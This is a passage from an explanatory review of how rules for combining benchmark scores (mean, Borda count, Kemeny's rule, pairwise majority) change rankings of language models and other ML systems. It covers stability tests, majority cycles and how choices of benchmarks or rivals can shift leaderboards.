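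Rofin and colleagues also asked which systems could become the Condorcet winner if organisers gave the tasks different weights. For each rival, the tasks on which a system beats that rival must together weigh at least as much as the tasks on which it loses. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find weights that meet all these constraints or show that none exist.

On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems can win under some choice of weights. For example, the T5 model wins if half of the weight is on accuracy in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and half is on exact matches in MultiRC, a reading test. On GLUE, only 9 of the 97 systems tested can win this way.

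In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven small language models by performance, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. When every measure had one vote, the Borda count favoured DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT, two compressed models, because each task had four measures of efficiency. With weights of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and bias, DistilBERT came first. When they made a separate Borda ranking for each of the three criteria and then combined the rankings with the same weights, ALBERT came first. An organiser who chooses the Borda count therefore still has to decide what counts as a voter, and that decision can change the winner.

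### Why the correlations differ so much

Rofin and colleagues report a τ of 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE between the Borda count and the mean. Colombo and colleagues report 0.92 and 0.91 for the same two rules on the same leaderboards.

The length of the lists may explain part of the gap on GLUE. Colombo and colleagues used 105 systems there and Rofin and colleagues used 30, and a shorter list of strong systems would contain more close pairs. But list length cannot explain the gap on SuperGLUE, where the lists had 24 and 22 systems.

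The two groups also seem to have used different columns of scores as voters. The leader in Colombo and colleagues' GLUE ranking has 1,430 Borda points. With 105 systems, one column can give a system at most 104 points, so they must have used at least 14 columns, although GLUE has nine tasks. Presumably a task with two metrics got two votes. Rofin and colleagues' leader has 260.5 points, with at most 29 per column, which suggests about ten columns. This difference could move some systems, but probably not enough to lower τ from 0.9 to 0.24.

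Rofin and colleagues report a τ of 0.24 for SuperGLUE, which is impossible if the overlaps they report are right. Both rules put the same five of the 22 systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom, which leaves the same ten in the middle. Any two systems from different groups must therefore be in the same order under both rules, and this covers 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 + 10 × 7 = 155 of the 231 pairs. Even if the rules disagreed on all of the other 76, τ would be (155 − 76)/231 = 0.34.

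The τ of 0.41 for GLUE is possible but hard to believe. With 30 systems, it means that the two rules order about 128 of the 435 pairs differently. Both rules put the same four systems first, in the same order, and have the same top seven and the same bottom seven. To reach 128, they would have to reverse more than 100 of the 120 pairs among the 16 systems in the middle.

The other correlations also look too low. For example, Rofin and colleagues report a τ of 0.56 between the arithmetic and geometric means on GLUE, although these two rules produce the same top seven. Their results for the bottom five include agreement rates of 0.33 and 0.67, which cannot occur with five systems.

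Such low values could come from mistakenly correlating two ordered lists of system labels instead of the systems' ranks, but this is only a guess. The published figures don't fully explain the difference between the studies. Colombo and colleagues' correlations are more believable than those of Rofin and colleagues, whose results for the top of the list are more reliable than their correlations.

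### Ten rules for one set of encoders

Matteucci and colleagues ranked their 32 encoders, which are methods for turning categories into numbers, by ten rules from earlier studies, treating each dataset as a voter. The rules included the mean and median score, the mean and median rank, the number of first places, and Kemeny's rule. Earlier comparisons of encoders had reached conflicting conclusions and had used different rules. One averaged ranks, for instance, and another used Kemeny's rule.

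Some of the ten rules gave similar rankings, but the results generally depended strongly on the rule. The complete rankings by mean and by median score had an average Spearman's correlation of 0.8. This measure compares the positions themselves and also runs from −1 to 1. The rules agreed less on which encoders were best than on the overall order.

The rankings also depended on which learning algorithm was trained on the encoded data to test the encoders. When Matteucci and colleagues switched from decision trees to support vector machines, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.3. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure, because it is for rankings on single datasets, which are noisier than combined ones.

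Part of the disagreement between rules may just reflect small differences between encoders, since even two sound rules may well produce different winners when several candidates are about equally good. With decision trees, a statistical test found no significant difference between the leading encoder's average rank and those of the others. With logistic regression, four encoders were significantly better than the rest.

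### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers mostly change the rule to check their own leaderboards, and they find smaller effects. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, combines three category scores with the harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals), which heavily penalises a weak category. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 (the paper gives 50.6), whereas the arithmetic mean is 70. But replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places, and Spearman's correlation was at least 0.995.

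*FinTrace* (2026) tests how models use software tools for long financial tasks, and ranks 13 of them by the mean of nine metrics. Kendall's τ between this ranking and one using the median was 0.974, which means that exactly one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. The top five were the same under both rules.

These two checks replace one cardinal rule with another. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also uses an ordinal rule, comparing average ranks with average accuracy. The two gave similar results, with GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B leading by average rank. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, uses Kemeny's rule to combine rankings from different metrics and tasks, alongside an ordinary average.

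*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It ranks 20 reasoning models by 72 methods on each of four mathematics competitions, using 80 attempts by each model at each competition's 30 questions. On each competition, the average τ between the accuracy ranking and the other 71 was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 of the others matched the accuracy ranking exactly. The lowest values, 0.68 to 0.79, came mainly from variants of minimax, variants of Nanson's rule (a relative of Baldwin's method), and methods that weight questions by difficulty.

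However, this agreement is partly built in. The voters here are attempts at single questions, and each attempt is either right or wrong. Hariri and colleagues describe the Borda count and Copeland's rule as using, for each pair of models, the number of attempts that one got right and the other got wrong. Let W(A, B) be the number that A got right and B got wrong. Attempts that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, so

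W(A, B) − W(B, A) = A's correct answers − B's correct answers.

A therefore beats B by pairwise majority exactly when A is more accurate, so there can be no majority cycle and both rules must rank the models by accuracy. This would not hold if each voter were a whole benchmark, because a ranking by benchmark score doesn't show how large each lead is. The study is thus only weak evidence that the rule makes little difference when a leaderboard combines many benchmarks.

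In Hariri and colleagues' data, using a single attempt per question, which leaves more to chance, typically changed the order of the models more than switching to another ranking method did. When they pooled all four competitions, the other methods had an average τ of 0.96 with the ranking by accuracy, which means about 4 of the 190 pairs of models were ordered differently. With only one attempt per question, even the best methods had an average τ of 0.865 with the ranking from all 80 attempts, or about 13 pairs.

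### No correct ranking to compare with

These re-rankings don't show which rule is right, because a real leaderboard has no known correct order, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Hariri and colleagues use average accuracy as their reference, partly because it is stable and easy to interpret. A method's agreement with that reference shows only that the method gives results similar to averaging.

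Total distance to the benchmarks' rankings is not a neutral measure either. Colombo and colleagues note that their method should do better than the mean on this measure because it is designed to minimise that distance, though only an exact Kemeny ranking is guaranteed to do so.

They also argue that the Borda count is more reliable because its ranking changes less than the mean's when they drop tasks at random. Stability is desirable, but a stable ranking can still be inaccurate. Alphabetical order, for example, would stay the same whichever tasks were dropped. In Hariri and colleagues' pooled data, single-attempt rankings under a version of Nanson's rule had a τ of 0.89 with that rule's own full ranking, the best such match of any method, but only 0.81 with the ranking by accuracy.

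A simulation can supply the missing true order, though the answer then depends on what the simulation assumes. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks with 20 questions each. They then corrupted some of the tasks so that these ranked the systems in reverse, and measured the share of pairs that each rule got wrong. The number of corrupted tasks it took to push this error above 75% depended on how far apart the systems were:

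| Rule | Corrupted tasks, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2, 3 or 5 |
| One-level Borda | 5, 7 or 10 |
| Two-level Borda | 10, 11 or 11 |

This looks like a strong result against the mean, but it is largely due to the size of the gaps. On an honest task, system n's score is centred on φn, where φ is between 0 and 1, so neighbouring systems are φ apart. On a corrupted task it is centred on −n, so they are always a full point apart, in the wrong order. With c corrupted tasks, each step from one system to the next changes the expected mean score by

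((20 − c)φ − c) / 20.

The mean reverses the true order when this is negative, which happens when φ < c/(20 − c). Two corrupted tasks can therefore reverse the order only if their gaps are more than nine times as large as those on the uncorrupted tasks, and five can only if their gaps are more than three times as large. If all the gaps were the same size, reversing the order would take more than ten corrupted tasks, about the same as for the two-level Borda count.

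The simulation therefore supports ordinal rules when the tasks with the widest gaps are misleading. If the widest gaps instead came from the most informative tasks, they would help the mean. Re-ranking a real leaderboard can't show which is the case, but it can show which positions depend on the rule. On GLUE, for example, the human baseline ranked fifteenth by the mean and second by plurality on the same scores. Which position is more appropriate depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to reward good results across all the tasks or the best result on a few.

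## Tests of stability and cycles in real benchmark data

The previous section compared rankings of the same scores under different rules. Another test is to change the data slightly under a fixed rule and see how easily the ranking changes. Zhang and Hardt measured how much seemingly harmless changes can alter the rankings of 18 published benchmark collections. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues counted how often pairwise majority fails to produce a ranking.

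### How much the benchmarks disagree

Zhang and Hardt first need a number for the disagreement between the benchmarks in a collection, which they call diversity. Add up each model's ranks over all the benchmarks, and let Σ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With n models and m benchmarks,

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (m²(n³ − n)).

If every benchmark produces the same ranking, the rank totals are as unequal as they can be, and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1. In the first section's table, A, B and C have rank totals of 17, 12 and 13, with an average of 14. So Σ is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and diversity is 1 − 168/1,176 = 0.86.

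A model's rank total is m × n minus its Borda points, so diversity is 1 when all the models tie in the Borda count. Condorcet's cycle and two benchmarks with opposite rankings both have a diversity of 1.

### Label noise as a test of the mean

The second quantity is sensitivity, which Zhang and Hardt define differently for cardinal and ordinal rules. For leaderboards that average scores, they imagine replacing some of each benchmark's answer labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels stays as it was, a model's expected score changes from s to

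αs + (1 − α)p,

where p is the expected score against random labels. The second term is the same for every model. The noise therefore leaves the models in order and shrinks all the gaps between them by the factor α. Zhang and Hardt regard the noisy benchmark as equivalent to the original, so in their view the leaderboard should not change.

They choose α separately for each benchmark and search for the combination that changes the leaderboard most. They let α fall as low as 0.01, or lower if the scores on one benchmark are more than a hundred times as spread out as on another. They report the share of model pairs whose order the noise reverses, and the largest move by any one model as a fraction of the n − 1 places it could move. The search uses gradient descent on a smoothed version of the problem, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

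For example, suppose we replace 90% of the labels on benchmarks 5, 6 and 7 in the first section's table and leave the other four benchmarks alone. If benchmark 7 has four answer options, A's score on it falls from 60 to 28.5, B's falls from 30 to 25.5, and C's rises from 20 to 24.5. The models stay in the same order on that benchmark, but A's lead over B shrinks from 30 points to 3. Excluding the terms common to all three models, the totals over the seven benchmarks are 336.8 for A, 338 for B and 344 for C. The overall ranking changes from A, B, C to C, B, A, the largest possible change by both measures.

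### Results for leaderboards that average

Zhang and Hardt applied the test to seven collections: GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MTEB (for numerical representations of text), VTAB (for image classifiers) and OpenLLM, a six-benchmark leaderboard of openly available language models. The table gives three of the results, with the largest move converted into a number of places.

| Collection | Benchmarks | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
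|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

On OpenLLM, the worst combination of noise reverses more pairs of models than it leaves in order. Zhang and Hardt offer two reasons why GLUE differs. GLUE consists mostly of similar text-classification tasks, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions. OpenLLM was also easier to enter, which may have let in more unusual models. A third reason may be that Zhang and Hardt kept only the top 100 of several thousand OpenLLM models. These models have similar averages, so small differences decide their order. GLUE is stable by only one of the two measures, since a single model can still move 62 of 86 possible places.

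Across the collections, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and 0.77 with the largest move. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a collection must trade diversity against stability. They also plotted two artificial collections, one with the same random ranking copied 100 times and one with 100 unrelated random rankings, and the real collections lie roughly on a line between them. The regression line was fitted with these two included. Zhang and Hardt don't state whether the correlations also include them, but if so, these extreme points would raise the correlations.

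The relationship between diversity and sensitivity also follows partly from their definitions. If every benchmark puts A above B, noise cannot reverse their order. Only pairs on which the benchmarks disagree can change places, so a collection with no diversity has no sensitivity. The size of the effect on real leaderboards is therefore more informative than the correlation.

As a check, Zhang and Hardt split the 1,000 image classes of ImageNet at random into 20 groups and treated each group as a benchmark. The ranking of 112 image classifiers hardly changed. Of all the collections they tested, only the one with 100 identical copies was more stable. This suggests that heavy noise does little harm when the parts of a collection measure the same thing. Zhang and Hardt maintain the results for all the collections online as *Bench Bench*.

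Benchmarks may disagree partly because some models have been better prepared for them than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems on which models rank quite differently. The rankings became much more alike after each model was adapted to the task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Rankings that already agreed still agreed after the adaptation. If this holds more widely, a high diversity score could partly reflect that only some developers had trained their models on similar questions.

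### Whether the changes are irrelevant

The case for calling these leaderboards unstable depends on whether label noise is an irrelevant change. By the formula above, the noisy ranking depends only on the sum of α × s over the benchmarks, which is a weighted mean with α as the weight. Noise can therefore change the ranking only if its amount differs between benchmarks, because that gives them unequal weights. The test in effect measures how much the ranking could change under the least favourable weights, with the largest about a hundred times the smallest.

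The noise multiplies each benchmark's scores by a separate factor and adds a separate constant, and by Sen's theorem no acceptable rule is immune to such changes. An organiser who uses the mean because a point is worth the same on every benchmark should expect the ranking to change when the noise makes points on one benchmark worth less. Zhang and Hardt's criticism is stronger against an organiser who uses the mean out of habit and has no particular reason to prefer equal weights to the ones that reverse the leaderboard.

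The two versions of a benchmark also differ statistically. The formula uses expected scores, but if only 1% of the labels on a 200-question benchmark remain, two original labels are left, and chance would largely decide the order of the models. That version is much less informative than the original, so it would be reasonable to give it a lower weight.

Even when Zhang and Hardt required each OpenLLM benchmark to keep at least half of its labels, so that no weight could be more than twice another, they could reverse 13% of the pairs and move one model about 45 places. When they lowered the minimum to 10%, the largest move ranged from 18% to 71% of the maximum across the real collections.

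Researchers who try a few plausible weights rather than searching for the worst ones usually find much smaller changes. *FinTrace*, the financial benchmark with nine metrics, also reports a version with twice as much weight on its three computed metrics as on the six that a language model judges. This reversed the order of one of the 78 pairs of models and kept the same three at the top. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investment-banking work, using marking criteria that experienced bankers weighted at 1, 3, 5 or 10. Stretching that scale to 1, 9, 25 and 100, or tripling the weight of one category of criteria at a time, never moved a model by more than one place. These weights apply to criteria within one benchmark, which probably agree with each other more than separate benchmarks do.

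Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, found larger effects when they ranked 304 models on a broad set of Chinese-language tests. They used three sets of weights, for general, professional and reasoning use, and recorded each model's largest change in rank. The overall figure was 11.4 places, presumably an average, and one model ranked 8th with balanced weights could fall to 32nd with professional ones. They compare this with about 5 places on traditional benchmarks and conclude that models have become more specialised. But a model can move more places on a longer list, so the comparison means little unless the lists were equally long. A move of 11.4 places is less than 4% of the maximum possible on a list of 304.

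The worst case is the relevant one if someone can choose the changes to favor a particular model. The next section covers this possibility.

### Adding weaker models to a win-rate leaderboard

Label noise can't test an ordinal rule, because it leaves every benchmark's expected order unchanged. For leaderboards that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched for the subset of the remaining 80% whose addition would change that order most. Under IIA, the order would not change. The sensitivity figures for the two kinds of leaderboard are not comparable, because each kind was given only the test it can fail and would score zero on the other.

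One of the eleven collections was BigCode, which tests code generation. Three others came from HELM and seven from HEIM, a version of HELM for models that generate images. On more than half of the collections, some model in the top group could move at least half the maximum distance. The paper's most prominent example is HEIM's automated measures of aesthetics, where adding weaker models could reverse the order of 40% of the pairs.

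These percentages represent small changes, because HEIM has 26 models and its top group has only five. Forty per cent of the pairs is four out of ten, and half of the maximum distance is two places. A change of two places among the top five is still important to a reader who wants to know which image generator is best. But groups this small can produce only a few different values, so the measure is coarse.

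The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61 for pairs reversed and 0.50 for the largest move. Zhang and Hardt suspect the cause is missing scores, which they had to fill in with estimates before computing diversity. Another possible reason is that they measured diversity over all the models but sensitivity only for the top group.

This test is also a search for the worst case among all subsets of the weaker models. But changes of order were also common when Rofin and colleagues added systems to GLUE at random, so they can occur without a search. Zhang and Hardt's test adds an estimate of how large such changes could be. Zhang and Hardt expect the problem to grow as leaderboards get longer, since each new model increases the number of subsets to search.

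### Cycles between metrics

Pairwise majority is immune to both tests in one respect. Neither label noise nor a new model changes which of two models does better on more benchmarks. But it can produce a cycle, and *Beyond Arrow* examines how often that happens when the voters are metrics. (In their study of benchmark rigging, Gordienko and colleagues use datasets as the voters.)

The data come from HELM's records for the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 23 language models from 2024 or earlier. The cycle on Formal Logic that the first section described comes from these scores:

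| Metric | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Response time (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Output length (bytes) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

This is a real cycle, but the third voter, output length, is a strange measure to use on MMLU. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model's output can be a single letter, which takes one byte, and a second byte might be only a space. Few users would care about this difference, yet it counts as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy over GPT-3.5. Without output length, GPT-4 would beat both rivals on accuracy and lose to both on time, so it would tie with each.

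Gordienko and colleagues also show that average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count, violates IIA on the same data. On High School World History, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank across accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Qwen1.5 moved up to third and GPT-3.5 to fourth, while Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

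When they repeated this on every subject, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects. A single reversal can easily happen, because 15 models make 105 pairs and three metrics produce many near-ties in average rank. The World History example is more troubling because the changes are near the top of the ranking.

### Profiles that cannot produce a cycle

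Whether cycles are a practical problem depends on which profiles occur. Gordienko and colleagues study three kinds of profile for which pairwise majority always produces a ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

A profile is *single-peaked* if we can place the models along one line, shared by all metrics, so that each metric's ranking falls as we move away from its top model in either direction. The top model may differ between metrics. For example, the models could be ordered by size. The smallest would rank first for speed, while a large one might rank first for accuracy.

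Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if a profile is single-peaked and the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd, the majorities form a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose we list the metrics in the order of their favourites along the line and call the middle metric's favourite M. The middle metric prefers M to any model on M's left, and so does every metric after it on the list, because their favourites are at M or further right. These metrics are a majority, so M beats every model to its left. By the same argument M beats every model to its right, so M is the Condorcet winner. If we remove M, the remaining profile is still single-peaked, so it also has a Condorcet winner, which comes second. Repeating this gives the full ranking.

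The paper's example is the subject Human Aging, with two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but the profile is single-peaked with the models in the order of the table, so Black's theorem guarantees a majority ranking without cycles. GPT-4-0613, in the middle of that order, comes first because it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 comes second because it beats GPT-4-1106 by a tenth of a second on time and about a hundredth of a byte on length. GPT-4-1106 comes last, although it is the most accurate model and 9 points more accurate than GPT-3.5.

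Gordienko and colleagues suggest that users who care more about accuracy count its ranking several times. With only three metrics, this leaves little room for compromise. Counting accuracy twice produces a tie whenever the other two metrics both oppose it, and counting it three times makes it a dictator, because the other two can never outvote it.

A profile is *group-separable* if every set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group goes on top, as when accuracy ranks all the large models above all the small ones and speed does the opposite. Ken-ichi Inada proved in the 1960s that group-separability also rules out cycles when the number of voters is odd. In any set of three models, one splits off from the other two, and each metric ranks it either above both or below both. That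 model therefore wins both of its majority contests or loses both, whereas in a cycle every model wins one and loses one.

A profile is *distance-restricted* to degree 1 if the Kendall distance between any two of its rankings is at most 1. All the rankings are then the same except that some may swap one particular pair of neighbours. Only that pair needs a majority vote, so there is no cycle, whether the number of metrics is odd or even. The condition requires nearly identical rankings, so it mostly helps when several metrics measure the same thing.

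None of these conditions is necessary to avoid a cycle. Three metrics can rank three models in 6³ = 216 ways. A profile of this size is single-peaked if some model is never last, which is true of 168 of them. Of the other 48, only 12 produce a majority cycle.

### How often the majorities are transitive

To see which conditions hold in practice, Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. Combined with the 57 subjects, these make 198,702 profiles. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.65% of them, against 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The results depended heavily on the metrics. For sets of three, where accuracy metrics are variants of whether the answer matches and efficiency metrics are time and length, they were:

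| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Four of the study's six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they accept. When two of three metrics give nearly the same ranking, the combined result is usually transitive simply because it follows that ranking. Of the 20 sets of three metrics, 16 contain at least two accuracy metrics. The overall figure of 93.65% is therefore too high for a leaderboard that combines separate goals, and its organisers should expect something closer to 80.84%.

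The hardest case is when a different candidate ranks first on each of accuracy, time and length. Of the 760 profiles like this, about a third met at least one of the three conditions.

The same paper reports a majority cycle on 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with 93.65% of profiles being transitive, because Gordienko and colleagues searched each subject for any three models and any three metrics that form a cycle. With 22 models and six metrics, each subject has up to 30,800 such combinations (1,540 sets of three models times 20 sets of three metrics). Even if only one combination in 10,000 were cyclic, a subject would have about three cycles on average. The search also replaced the near-identical measures of accuracy with some other metrics, including the probabilities that models assign to text.

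The second figure is an average over fixed and mostly small sets of models. The 60 sets that the researchers drew at random have three to five models each. They picked the other 23 by hand, and these range from three to nine, but only five of the 83 sets have more than five models. Larger sets were less often transitive:

| Models and metrics | HELM profiles | Random profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 metrics | 98.3% | 94.4% |
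| 5 models, 3 metrics | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 models, 3 metrics | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 models, 4 metrics | 58.5% | 0.03% |

The rows for nine models come from a single set, and some of the failures with four metrics involve ties rather than cycles. Still, the decline is expected. If 1.7% of all sets of three models are cyclic, a list of 22 models has about 25 cycles for each choice of three metrics. A user comparing three or four models will therefore rarely meet a cycle, but an organiser ranking the whole list by accuracy, time and length will almost certainly meet several.

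A transitive ranking can still be unstable. Gordienko and colleagues redrew the questions at random for the 3,825 profiles with a transitive ranking by accuracy, time and length, so that some questions appeared more than once and others not at all. The original winner still beat every rival in 87.1% of the redrawn samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

Cycles may be rarer when the voters are different ways of scoring the same answers. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) treats 45 scoring policies as voters ranking four models. There were no cycles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the Condorcet winner, clearly ahead of three models that were close together. Since all 45 policies scored the same outputs, their agreement is less surprising than agreement between 45 benchmarks would be.

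### What to publish when there is no full ranking

Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the profile on each dataset before choosing what to report. If one of the three conditions holds on every dataset, the organiser can use pairwise majority on each, then combine the rankings with a method that picks the most central one, much as a median does for numbers. If the conditions fail, the organiser should still compute the majorities and publish the ranking if it is transitive. If it isn't, they should look for a Condorcet winner, which can exist even when the models below it form a cycle.

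If there is no Condorcet winner, the last step is to find the Smith set, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. The organiser can publish this set as a shortlist, along with the conflicting comparisons inside it, and let users choose by what matters most to them. On Formal Logic, the Smith set contains all three models, and a user who cares mainly about accuracy would choose GPT-4, the most accurate of them.

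The procedure often gives a useful answer even where the conditions almost never hold:

| Source of the data | Profiles | At least one condition holds | Transitive ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's MMLU records | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The first row uses accuracy, time and length. PMLB and OpenML are collections of datasets for older kinds of classifier. The PMLB test ranks six classifiers by accuracy and two measures of robustness, and the OpenML test ranks seven by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only 4 of the 80 OpenML datasets met a condition, but 40 had a transitive ranking, and another 21 had a Condorcet winner but no transitive ranking. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set was smaller than the full list of classifiers.

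A shortlist of this kind can include models that nobody should choose. In Saari's example with 30 voters, Elaine also beats Fred, which completes a cycle of head-to-head wins. All six candidates are therefore in the Smith set, even though every voter ranks Deanna, Elaine and Fred below Connie. An organiser can fix this by removing any model that another model beats on every metric. In the example, this would leave Ann, Barb and Connie.

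## Influencing the ranking by choosing benchmarks, rivals or training data

The worst cases in the previous section matter most if somebody has a reason to look for them. In social choice theory, Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from any set of ranked ballots, when at least three candidates could win. Under any such rule, unless one voter always decides the winner, there is some election in which a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

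For example, B leads C by 9 points to 8 under the Borda count in the first section's table. If benchmarks 1 and 2 were people who wanted C to win, they could both claim to rank B last instead of second. B would drop to 7 points and C would win with 8. If only one of them did this, B and C would tie at 8.

The theorem fits leaderboards poorly, because a benchmark has no preferred winner and its ranking simply follows from the scores. Developers, who want their models near the top, and operators, who run the leaderboard, do have an interest in the result. They have no votes, but they can change which benchmarks count, which models are listed, and how well a model does on questions it has already seen. Election theory has a closer match for each of these. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied "control", in which the organiser of an election changes the result by adding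 or deleting voters or candidates. Later work added bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Adding or deleting a benchmark is what voting theory calls control by adding or deleting voters. The next table shows the effect of three such changes to the first section's seven benchmarks.

| Benchmarks counted | Mean | Borda count | Kemeny's rule |
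|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Two near-copies of benchmark 5 added | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Two of benchmarks 1 to 4 deleted | A, B, C | B, then A and C tied | B, A, C |
| Benchmark 7 deleted | B, C, A | B and C tied, then A | C, B, A |

C leads under Kemeny's rule because it beats each rival on 4 benchmarks to 3. The two near-copies both rank the models B, A, C, so adding them makes C lose to each rival by 5 to 4 and fall from first place to last, even though they contain almost no new information about the models. Adding them does not change the rankings under the mean or the Borda count, but deleting benchmark 7 alone changes the leader under the mean.

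Duplicates can also get into a collection by accident. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) notes that two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a collection for image classifiers, use the same pictures of simple shapes. One task is to count the objects and the other is to judge how far away they are. That kind of picture therefore counts twice in the average.

The same paper measures how much the choice of tasks matters. Its SuperGLUE test ranked about 55 models, mostly variants of one basic design, by their mean score on every possible selection of the eight tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four tasks, six different models came first, and the order of the top three differed in nearly 60 of the selections. On Long Range Arena, a comparison of eleven models built for long inputs, leaving out one task, ListOps, moved a model from outside the top three to first place.

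Only six of the 55 models could lead the ranking. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) found a much larger share of possible leaders. They tested 13 forecasting methods on what they describe as 13 datasets, although they list 14, and looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
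|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | not given | 77% (10 of 13) |

Papers in this field typically report three to six datasets, so a selection of four would not look unusual. Informer and TCN each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a researcher could present either as the best of the 13 methods by choosing the right five datasets. The share is probably higher than for SuperGLUE because the datasets were more varied and there were over 700 ways to choose four of them. These percentages count the methods that have at least one favourable selection. They do not measure how many selections are favourable or how often researchers look for one.

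Random selections usually distort the ranking less. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) ranks ten models that classify recordings of brain activity on 22 tasks, and compares this ranking with those from random sets of five tasks. The median Spearman's correlation was 0.92, but 95% of the values lay between 0.67 and 0.99, so an unlucky or deliberate choice could still change the order considerably. A typical set of five tasks showed a statistically significant difference for only 2 of the 45 pairs of models, compared with 15 when all 22 tasks were used. Much of the reordering therefore involves models that the data can't reliably separate.

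Cherry-picking can also make a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately worthless method whose inventors report only the twenty datasets on which it beats its baseline. The paper cites real studies that report results on 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without giving a reason, and says that outsiders can't tell whether such a choice was innocent. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on average over 66 datasets, but reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression can make it look like the better method.

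Developers of language models have the same opportunity when they announce a model. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that they can publish its results on the benchmarks where it does well and leave out the rest. When a leaderboard has a fixed list of benchmarks, its operator makes that choice instead of the developer.

Even when the benchmarks are fixed, the choice of questions and test settings can affect the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied how it sampled questions from a large pool. The average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and a model's rank changed significantly in about half of the comparisons between sampling methods. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) kept the questions the same and changed settings such as the order of answer options and how replies were scored. Across 26 configurations, 8 of the 12 models reached the top three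 at least once. Mixtral 8x7B ranked eleventh under the reference settings and first, in a near-tie, under another configuration.

### Rules that ignore duplicate benchmarks

One remedy is to use a rule that gives the same ranking however many copies of a benchmark the collection contains. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes the best-known such rule, Nash averaging. It weights the benchmarks using an imaginary game in which one player chooses a model, the other chooses a benchmark, and the first player's payoff is the model's score on that benchmark. Each player can choose at random with fixed probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own probabilities. The rule uses the second player's equilibrium probabilities as the benchmark weights and ranks models by their weighted mean score. If there are several equilibria,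 it uses the one with the most even probabilities.

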